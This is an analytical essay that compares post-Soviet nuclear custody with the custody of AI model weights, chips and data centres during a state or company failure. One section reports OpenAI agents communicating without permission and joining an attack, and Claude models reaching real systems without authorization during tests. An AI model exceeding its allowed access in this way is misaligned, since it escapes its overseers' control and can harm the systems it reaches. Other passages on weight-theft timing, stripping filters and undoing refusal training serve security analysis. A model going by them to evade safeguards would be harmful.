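**A willing recipient.** The Stimson Center, a Washington research group, wrote that the programs were possible "only when Moscow was a supplicant and when Washington was generous". Even then, some Russian officials were wary. Russia grew less willing once it had money again, and it ended nearly all the work in 2014. In *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, Dvorkin (2015) thought the programs might one day be useful again, but he could not predict when new agreements would be possible.

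A government that regarded its AI as the key to recovery would probably be at least as suspicious, and with reason, since its rivals might want the models and engineers for themselves. In a civil conflict, several governments might also claim the same data centre. A smaller ally with a few large data centres would be a more promising case, much as Kazakhstan was when it invited the Americans to take away the uranium at Ulba.

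In 1991 the United States was stable, and as the richest country in the world it could easily pay for the rescue out of its defence budget. It could probably pay again if China broke down. But if the United States itself broke down, only China would have a comparable AI industry, and American officials would be very reluctant to let Chinese specialists into their laboratories. A group of American allies might be more acceptable, but a financial crisis severe enough to break the American government would also damage the allies' governments.

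Almost four years after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Defense Department had barely begun to spend its money for protecting nuclear material. The delay did less harm than it might have, because stealing uranium was slow. Smirnov spent months carrying uranium out a little at a time. A thief with the right access could copy a model's weights much faster, possibly before a foreign government had decided whom to contact. Chips and people move more slowly, so foreign help that took months to arrive might still reach many of them in time.

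Once the Americans had flown the uranium out of Ulba, Kazakhstan no longer had it. AI chips can also be moved or disabled, but removing one copy of a model's weights leaves any other copies in place.

Time is the hardest of the four to make up for. A donor can set money aside in advance and a frightened government may change its mind, but no aid program can recall a file that has already spread. A rescue could still help in other ways, by paying staff, keeping the power on for security systems, or shutting down hardware. Its organizers would have to plan this before the crisis, which the American government did not do before 1991.

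### Verification arrangements that could outlast a government

Much of the 2026 writing on nuclear lessons for AI is about verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds that people in AI often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Arms control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping their promises to each other, for example about numbers of missiles.

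IAEA safeguards are closer to custody, since they aim to detect missing material in time. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* goes through the agency's tools one by one to see which could work for AI. But the agency depends on governments to report losses and let inspectors in, and inspectors reached Sukhumi only after its uranium was gone.

Panda and McKeon think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The two sides eventually agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. *Trust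 but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) stresses that verification tools differ greatly in strength and tries to measure how intensive they are.

Daley gives the example of an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain size. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run office would compare these records with inventories of chips. He designed this to reduce surprise between two functioning rivals. It could also be useful after a breakdown, because an office outside the country would still have a list of where the chips had been. The new Russian government and its American helpers had no such list for uranium in 1992.

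He also explains why the two countries might never agree to it. Every check that reassures one side may reveal something valuable about the other, and better AI tools for analysing the records would find more secrets as well as more violations. A country that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to join. Baker's optimism about hardware does not remove this problem, because the records would reveal secrets even if they could be collected.

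Some nuclear arrangements did survive the Soviet collapse. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on AI treaties, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspections began in 1988 and outlasted the Soviet government that had agreed to them. Also in 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to measure nuclear explosions together. RAND similarly concludes from the coded locks that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

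Panda and McKeon therefore recommend doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely, and they propose an exchange between nuclear and AI verification experts. In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. That order makes sense for a country worried about its own breakdown, because the country can keep an inventory of its models and chips, and decide who would take charge of them in an emergency, without revealing anything to a rival.

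## Custody of model weights if a state or company fails

The most capable AI models mostly belong to companies. The Soviet state owned its warheads and uranium, so its collapse put all of them at risk. An AI company and its government can fail separately. If the government breaks down, a rich company may keep paying its staff for a while, but it can no longer count on anyone to arrest a person who steals its model weights.

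### Where the weights are

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some never to leave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since described such a case. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had an unreleased model, Model 2, one of many exploratory versions it trains for its own use. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

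Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to mention it. A government that compiled its inventory from public releases would miss models like it. Kazakhstan's officials similarly did not know about their naval uranium until they came across it.

A developer also keeps several copies of each model, on the machines that trained it, on the servers that run it for customers, and usually in backups. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, though companies would probably confine them to data centres over time. A company can't simply lock the weights away, as an army can leave a warhead in a bunker for years, because it earns money from a model only while customers can reach it online.

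### RAND's security levels and what companies have reached

The standard reference on guarding weights is a RAND study (2024) that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the study by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote it, counts 38 ways of attacking weights and five levels of security against them. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target.

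Limiting access is the simplest protection. Most employees can use a model without access to its weights, so a company can give them an interface that returns only the model's answers. Encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key, although a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Monitoring software looks for unusual logins and large transfers. RAND expected the size of frontier models to help, because a thief would have to move terabytes of data unnoticed.

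*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that security assessments placed both companies at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Outsiders can't check the rating closely, because neither company would want to publish its weaknesses in detail. But Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were not enough against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed hackers, and a company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem. The technical blog ai.rud.is (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report and noted that one part of the company's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

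Rosen thought better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, wanted the government to require companies to do more. Her case is strong because a company bears the full burden of slower research but only part of the harm if someone steals its model.

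Level 3 may also protect against fewer attackers than it did in 2024. In a report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) says AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between state hacking operations and individuals. A criminal group that RAND would have placed well below a state may now be able to attempt some of the same attacks.

### How a breakdown would weaken the safeguards

Access limits work best when the people with access are well paid and have a realistic fear of prosecution. If a company missed its payroll, its engineers would still have valid credentials and could be tempted to steal the weights, just as Smirnov began stealing uranium at Podolsk after inflation had made his wages worthless. Fear might be as strong a motive as debt. An engineer could hand over the weights because an armed group had threatened his family. He could also make a private copy to keep them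 from a faction about to seize the building, but nobody would be guarding that copy.

Digital security also needs constant upkeep. Staff have to install updates, revoke the credentials of people who leave and decide which alerts are real. A neglected server connected to the internet would probably become vulnerable sooner than the Russian sites with neglected alarms did, because attackers quickly exploit newly discovered flaws.

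A power cut weakens the security of model weights less than that of uranium. It disables the cameras in both cases, but it also shuts down the network over which a thief could copy the weights, so the thief has to enter the building and take the drives.

AI companies already depend on the state for some of their protection. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, an intelligence firm, as saying that foreign spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Rosen wanted the government to give the companies classified threat assessments. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility rather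 than a private business decision.

Government protection would help in normal times and would make a company's bankruptcy less dangerous, because the company would not be paying the guards. But it would make a breakdown of the state more dangerous, as reliance on the police did at the Soviet institutes. A company that accepted government protection would therefore be wise to keep its own guards, logs and emergency plans.

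A company that keeps copies of its weights in foreign data centres relies on a contract and on the host government to respect it. If the company stopped paying, or its own government could no longer retaliate, the host might keep the machines and whatever was on them. The company could protect a backup stored abroad by holding the encryption keys at home, as Moscow held the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine. But a foreign data centre that serves customers needs a working key on its machines, so its host would be closer to having a usable model than Ukraine was to having a usable missile.

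### Leaks and break-ins

RAND cited press reports that model weights had leaked from Meta in 2023 and from the French developer Mistral in 2024, and judged that at least one of the two models was among the best at the time. Neither company could take the copies back. The confirmed incidents from 2026 involved access to models and company code rather than leaked weights.

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. A few contractors at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's systems, and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters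 that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

The company responded quickly, but its own monitoring had not found the problem. Most of the early uranium thefts were also discovered by outsiders or by luck. A failing company might have no staff left to read a tip.

*Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code. They were working under a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). The exercise resembles the one at Arzamas-16, where testers tried to carry nuclear material past the sentries, but one successful break-in does not show how often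 OpenAI's defenses would fail. Companies can also guard model weights separately from code.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions and fictional characters, is a small example of an AI company failing. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. By 2026 it was losing $8 million a month, and compute made up 45 percent of its costs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). It also had large legal bills from lawsuits over harm to young users, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without those bills. Its chief executive had just left for Disney and taken many of the technical staff with him, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026).

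Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The next day it asked the court to restate a worldwide freeze on claims against it and to let it pay up to $2.5 million to the vendors that stored its data and ran its platform. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company said it could not replace these vendors and that losing them could wipe out its data. Paying them would avoid the kind of lapse that unpaid electricity bills caused at Russian nuclear sites in 1998.

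The court then set rules for an auction. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), which reproduces the official notice, describes a sale of substantially all the company's assets, free of earlier claims. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract included none of them and transferred the assets "as is".

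On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and user data. The company tried to keep the backer's name secret, but the judge approved the bidder only on condition that the company disclose it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts the opening bid at $10 million.

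Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million for assets that include the AI models. Disney is paying $20 million for a separate, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement, says that accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. The sale still needs court approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

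If it does, the process will have taken about eleven weeks. The company stayed in operation throughout, and a judge could force a secretive buyer to identify its backer. Nobody could do anything similar for the uranium in Sukhumi. The comparison supports the view that a company's failure is much less dangerous than a state's.

It is weak evidence about frontier weights, because Character.AI's models were not among the most capable and the states' dispute was over users' private chats. A bankruptcy court mainly tries to get a good price for the creditors. If the main asset were a model that could help its owner break into banks' computer systems, the highest bidder might be the worst owner, and officials would struggle to vet a buyer that had existed for a day. The US government can block some foreign purchases on security grounds, but it would have to act before the sale closed.

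A frontier developer would also be worth far more than $32 million, so a larger company would probably buy it before it reached an auction. And a court cannot easily tell whether a departing engineer has kept a copy of the weights.

### Copying leaves the inventory unchanged

The nuclear comparison is weakest on the act of theft itself. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and a company stores each one in a single byte. The whole model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a line that carries one gigabit per second takes:

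8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At two bytes per parameter it would take about four and a half hours. Smirnov's thefts at Podolsk took some five months.

A company can slow the transfer by capping outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same terabyte would take more than nine days, which gives monitoring staff a reasonable chance of noticing. Without a cap, a company that needed 90 minutes to respond, as Anthropic did with its contractors, could interrupt a 2.2-hour transfer only if somebody raised the alarm in the first 43 minutes.

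A material balance can expose losses at a uranium plant, but it does not work for model weights. If a company has four authorized copies of a model and a thief makes a fifth, its staff will still count four. The only evidence of the theft will be in records of logins and data transfers, which an insider may be able to alter. A list of authorized copies is useful in an emergency, however, because officials can use it to identify which machines to protect or wipe.

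Recovering stolen weights also achieves little, because police who seized a drive of them would not know how many copies the thief had made. By contrast, once Czech police had seized the Prague uranium, nobody could use it in a bomb.

A stolen model also comes without some of its safeguards. Many warheads have coded locks that a thief would have to defeat, but some of an AI model's filters are separate programs that the developer runs alongside it, so someone who stole the weights could leave those filters behind. For example, Anthropic's widely available model, Fable 5, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters, according to ai.rud.is. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. The weights retain that training, but people who have them can undo it cheaply by training the model further (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

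Weights are easier to secure than uranium in one respect, because their owner can destroy them quickly. Russia took 20 years to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. A company could delete a model in minutes. It could also destroy an encryption key, which would disable every copy encrypted with it, including copies its staff could no longer reach. This would work only if no unencrypted copy had leaked and someone was willing to give the order. Creditors would object to erasing what might be the company's most valuable asset, just as Russian institutes held on to their uranium.

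### Open release and distillation

AI capability also spreads without theft, because some developers publish their weights and can't take them back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks governments can still reduce the danger by applying export controls at the right points, but agrees that the developer loses control on publication. The collapse of a state or company could lead to more such releases. Employees who expected a hostile group to seize a model might publish it to prevent a monopoly, and a buyer in a bankruptcy might also publish it unless the sale terms or the law forbade it.

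Capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The developer has no access to the stronger model's weights, and its own model may gain some but not all of the stronger one's abilities. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused China-based AI companies of systematically distilling American models, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among other laboratories, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

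Financial trouble could make distillation easier. A company short of money has less reason to question a customer who pays for millions of answers, and fewer staff to investigate. If the service shuts down, distillation stops, but anyone who has stolen the weights can still use them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats a developer's methods separately from its model weights because the methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can be passed on in a short conversation.

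Open release and distillation both limit what a thief gains by stealing weights. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put open models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. By mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues described open models as catching up within a few months. The most serious thefts would therefore involve models like Model 2, which are more capable than anything the public can use.

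### How stolen weights age

A thief's advantage shrinks as better models appear, even if nobody catches him. But a copied model does not wear out as a warhead does. It will work as well in 12 years as it does today, provided whoever holds it has chips that can run it.

Whether a stolen model becomes less dangerous with age depends on what the thief wants to do with it. Last year's model may be nearly worthless to a company or an army competing with rivals, but a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon stays good enough when a better one comes out. That danger falls only if defences improve, for example if laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA more thoroughly or hospitals get better vaccines.

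Running a model is also much cheaper than training it. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and estimated that a thousand tokens of output, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent. At that rate, $78 million would buy roughly 12 trillion words. The figures are old, but they show why a thief who couldn't afford to train a frontier model might still be able to run one.

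### AI systems inside a weakened organization

Unlike uranium, an AI system can act on its own. In August 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had communicated without permission and taken part in an attack on another company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

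These tests, run with safeguards off in Anthropic's case, show that an ordinary setup mistake can be enough to let a model reach systems it should not. Such mistakes would become more common in an organization that had lost half its engineers. The tests do not show that a model would try to copy its own weights or escape from a failing company. Stix and colleagues also note that AI systems inside a company may have privileged access to its other AI systems. An agent with such access is in effect an insider, and it would keep working after its human supervisors had stopped coming in.

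AI could also help a weakened organization protect itself. Monitoring software doesn't need wages and can't be coerced through threats to family, so it could keep checking logins and transfers after most of the security staff had left. It would still need electricity, and it would have to cut off access automatically if nobody was there to respond to its alerts.

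## Custody of AI chips and data centres if a state fails

Of everything an AI developer has to guard, chips are the closest match to uranium. Nobody can copy a chip over a network, so if a site loses a server, a careful count will reveal the loss. A thief who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run them.

### What chips and fissile material have in common

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains why chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Large AI projects need thousands of chips, housed in buildings that outsiders can find because they use a lot of electricity. An owner can lock people out of a building, and officials can count the chips inside.

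Chips are also expensive, and few firms can make them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data centre in Tennessee, puts the centre's cost at $35.8 billion, or about $81,000 per chip including the buildings and power equipment. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the four largest chip designers used around 90 percent of two scarce inputs in 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A government trying to track new chips can therefore start with a handful of companies.

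The number of chips that matters is harder to define than the amount of uranium, for which inspectors use a figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running one copy takes much less. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes an advertisement for servers that each have eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1.128 terabytes of memory. One such server could only just hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A criminal could run one stolen model on a server or two, but an army that wanted thousands of AI agents would need a large part of a data centre.

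### Where the comparison breaks down

Uranium gives off some radiation, which an exit monitor may pick up, but chips give off none, so customs officers depend on paperwork, tips and opening boxes. Chips also have many ordinary uses, so possessing a server is not suspicious in the way that possessing a kilogram of highly enriched uranium is almost anywhere. American rules restrict the sale of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 to China and Russia, but the card was made for gamers, and a Chinese company has listed it on the shopping site Alibaba.

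Stolen chips are useless without electricity, cooling and people to maintain them, so a large stock is harder to hide and easier to disable than a jar of uranium powder.

People can also use chips without touching them. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. If the report is right, an inspector counting the chips would not have detected this, because none would have been missing.

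### How much a large site holds

The table gives Epoch AI's late November 2026 estimates for the three sites with the most power, and figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding the power used for cooling. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power | H100-equivalents |
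|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Colossus 2 was at about 946 megawatts in the summer, when Horinger had about 7 percent of its computing power. Since Colossus 2's latest expansion, that share has fallen to about 5.5 percent. Horinger's Huawei chips are also weaker, so a thief would need three or four of them to match one from Colossus 2. A breakdown in the United States would therefore put far more computing power at risk at a single site than a breakdown in China would.

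A company filing lists clusters of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 processors, which puts the 946-megawatt stage at about 440,000 chips. One percent of those, or 4,400 chips, would fill 550 eight-chip servers. If each server weighed 140 kilograms, together they would weigh 77 tonnes, enough to fill several heavy lorries. The chips at Colossus 2 generally come in larger racks, which are harder to move and reinstall.

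The thieves would then need electricity to run the chips. At the site's average of about 2.15 kilowatts per chip, 4,400 chips need roughly 9.5 megawatts, plus cooling. An army or a large company could arrange that, but a gang probably could not. A gang could still run a few servers in an ordinary commercial building.

Foreign helpers could fly the chips out of a small site, as the Americans did with the uranium at Ulba. All 440,000 chips from Colossus 2 would weigh around 7,700 tonnes, so disabling them on site would make more sense.

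### What could happen to a data centre in a breakdown

Large cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A faction that wanted the chips would usually have to take them from a private owner, who might be abroad and able to cut off access remotely. But soldiers who seized a data centre could disconnect it from the network, and technicians could install new software. Most of these machines don't need a code held elsewhere to run, unlike the missiles in Ukraine, whose launch codes were held in Moscow.

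The faction would still need fuel and skilled staff. Colossus 2 draws power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, so a group that held the building but not the turbines or their gas supply might be able to do little with it. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use the site, and the faction could gain access to any of their data on the machines.

A power failure would stop anyone from using the chips, although looters could still carry the servers away. If the power stayed on, automated systems might keep accepting jobs from customers whom nobody was checking. This could not last indefinitely, because someone has to pay for gas and replace failed parts. But a few weeks might be long enough for a serious cyberattack, and no chips would be missing from the inventory afterwards.

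A foreign government might also attack a site to keep a faction from using it. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists physical strikes on data centres among the ways a state could stop a rival's AI project, and recommends building the centres far from cities.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the attacks as part of a strategy of responding to military force by inflicting economic harm.

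Six months later, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles (TechSpot, 2026, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*), but the only source is Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

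The strikes affected plans for new sites too. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates.

This is good evidence that data centres are fragile and slow to repair, even for one of the world's richest companies. It is weaker evidence about custody, because both governments stayed in control and Amazon could tell customers to move their data elsewhere. None of these reports describes troops occupying a data centre or looters taking chips. In a failed state, the servers that survived a strike might be left unguarded in a damaged building.

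### Chip smuggling under working governments

The illegal chip trade gives a better idea of what might happen to a failing state's chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the middle estimate, these chips would provide about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

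Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The similarity of the results is somewhat reassuring, but both methods use some of the same cases, and Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, using a range of 10 to 80 percent.

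Two cases make up most of the alleged total:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of servers to China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are like a gap in a plant's uranium accounts, which calls for an explanation but does not prove theft.

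Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. A plea deal in a smaller case covers 1,776 H100 chips that apparently reached China.

Customs records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that for 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion gap is hard to dismiss, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

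Southeast Asia and Hong Kong are the usual route for smuggled AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million and labelled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). It contained only 30 servers (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*).

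Some sellers advertise openly. On 12 October the Chinese company Runli Tech advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips on its Russian-language Telegram channel, saying they were in Malaysia and would go to Russia through Hong Kong. The advertisement does not prove that anyone bought the servers, but WireScreen found trade records of the company's earlier shipments of semiconductors and servers to Russia. After the United States imposed new licensing rules in November on shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, the company warned customers that chips in Malaysia might no longer be legal to re-export.

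All this happened while the governments involved were working normally. The alleged cases alone come to more than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, while the uranium in the confirmed thefts of 1992 to 1995 was about 0.001 percent of what the Soviet Union had made. Smugglers get a much larger share of chips because they can buy them through a front company instead of robbing a guarded store.

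Smirnov stole uranium without knowing who would buy it, whereas an unpaid data centre manager who stole chips could find a dealer online the same day. Most buyers would probably want the chips for ordinary business, so the average stolen server is much less dangerous than stolen uranium. But a buyer who planned to do harm could use the same dealers without standing out.

### Location checks and chip registries

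Congress is considering a law that would make exported chips easier to trace. The Chip Security Act would let the US Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, statements from companies and electronic location checks. In a location check, a computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no farther away than:

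200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

A chip that passes this test from Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Hong Kong. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The physics is simple, but making the replies impossible to fake is harder.

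The bill is not yet law. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring surprise ones, so a smuggler could hide evidence before the inspectors arrived. She has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors have the same worry.

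Without a functioning government, inspections would probably be the first of these methods to stop, since inspectors need safe access, which they lacked for years at Sukhumi. Company statements are worth little if nobody can punish a false one. Electronic checks could continue from abroad, but only while the chips had power and an internet connection. In a blackout, thousands of chips would stop responding at once, and officials could not tell the stolen ones from those that were merely switched off. Somebody would also have to act on the results, because the committee's text requires a way to detect diversion but does not require chips to shut down.

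The bill's larger gap for this purpose is that it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, while 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The bill could help if Malaysia's government broke down, but it would not cover the chips at Colossus 2 if the US government broke down.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes an international registry, which could cover both chips and data centres. It would be fairly easy to start because there are few manufacturers. A copy kept abroad would survive a government's collapse, like the records in the US-Chinese office that Daley imagined, but it would go out of date once people stopped reporting sales and transfers.

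Without a registry, outsiders rely heavily on satellite pictures, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does for sites in Tennessee and the Emirates. The pictures show buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside. In November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its power estimate barely changed (Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*). A government can use estimates this rough to decide which buildings to protect, but they would not reveal the theft of 550 servers.

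### How a stolen stock ages

Chips lose their relative value quickly because the world keeps adding better ones. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how fast the total capacity to run AI agents rose in the year to mid-2026. A thief whose stock stayed the same would be left with this fraction of his original share:

1 ÷ 4.6 ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent

If a thief's chips started as 1 percent of the world's capacity, they would make up 0.22 percent after one year and, if the world's capacity kept growing at the same rate, about 0.05 percent after two. Measured by raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times, his share would fall more slowly, to 0.38 percent after a year. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen kilogram would be almost unchanged a century later.

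As with stolen weights, the ageing of stolen chips matters much less to someone who wants to run one dangerous model than to a faction competing with a major power. The thief's share of the world's computing power falls because other people buy new chips, but his own chips work as fast as before. Better software may let them run the model faster. Parts wear out, but a small group could keep a few machines going by taking spares from the rest.

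Fast replacement also leaves owners with growing stocks of old chips that they have little reason to guard. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists verifying that companies retire obsolete chips as one of the harder problems of compute security. Soviet plants stopped tracking uranium once they had written it off as scrap or waste, and a data centre would repeat this mistake if it wrote off its old servers without destroying them.

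## AI researchers and engineers if a state or company fails

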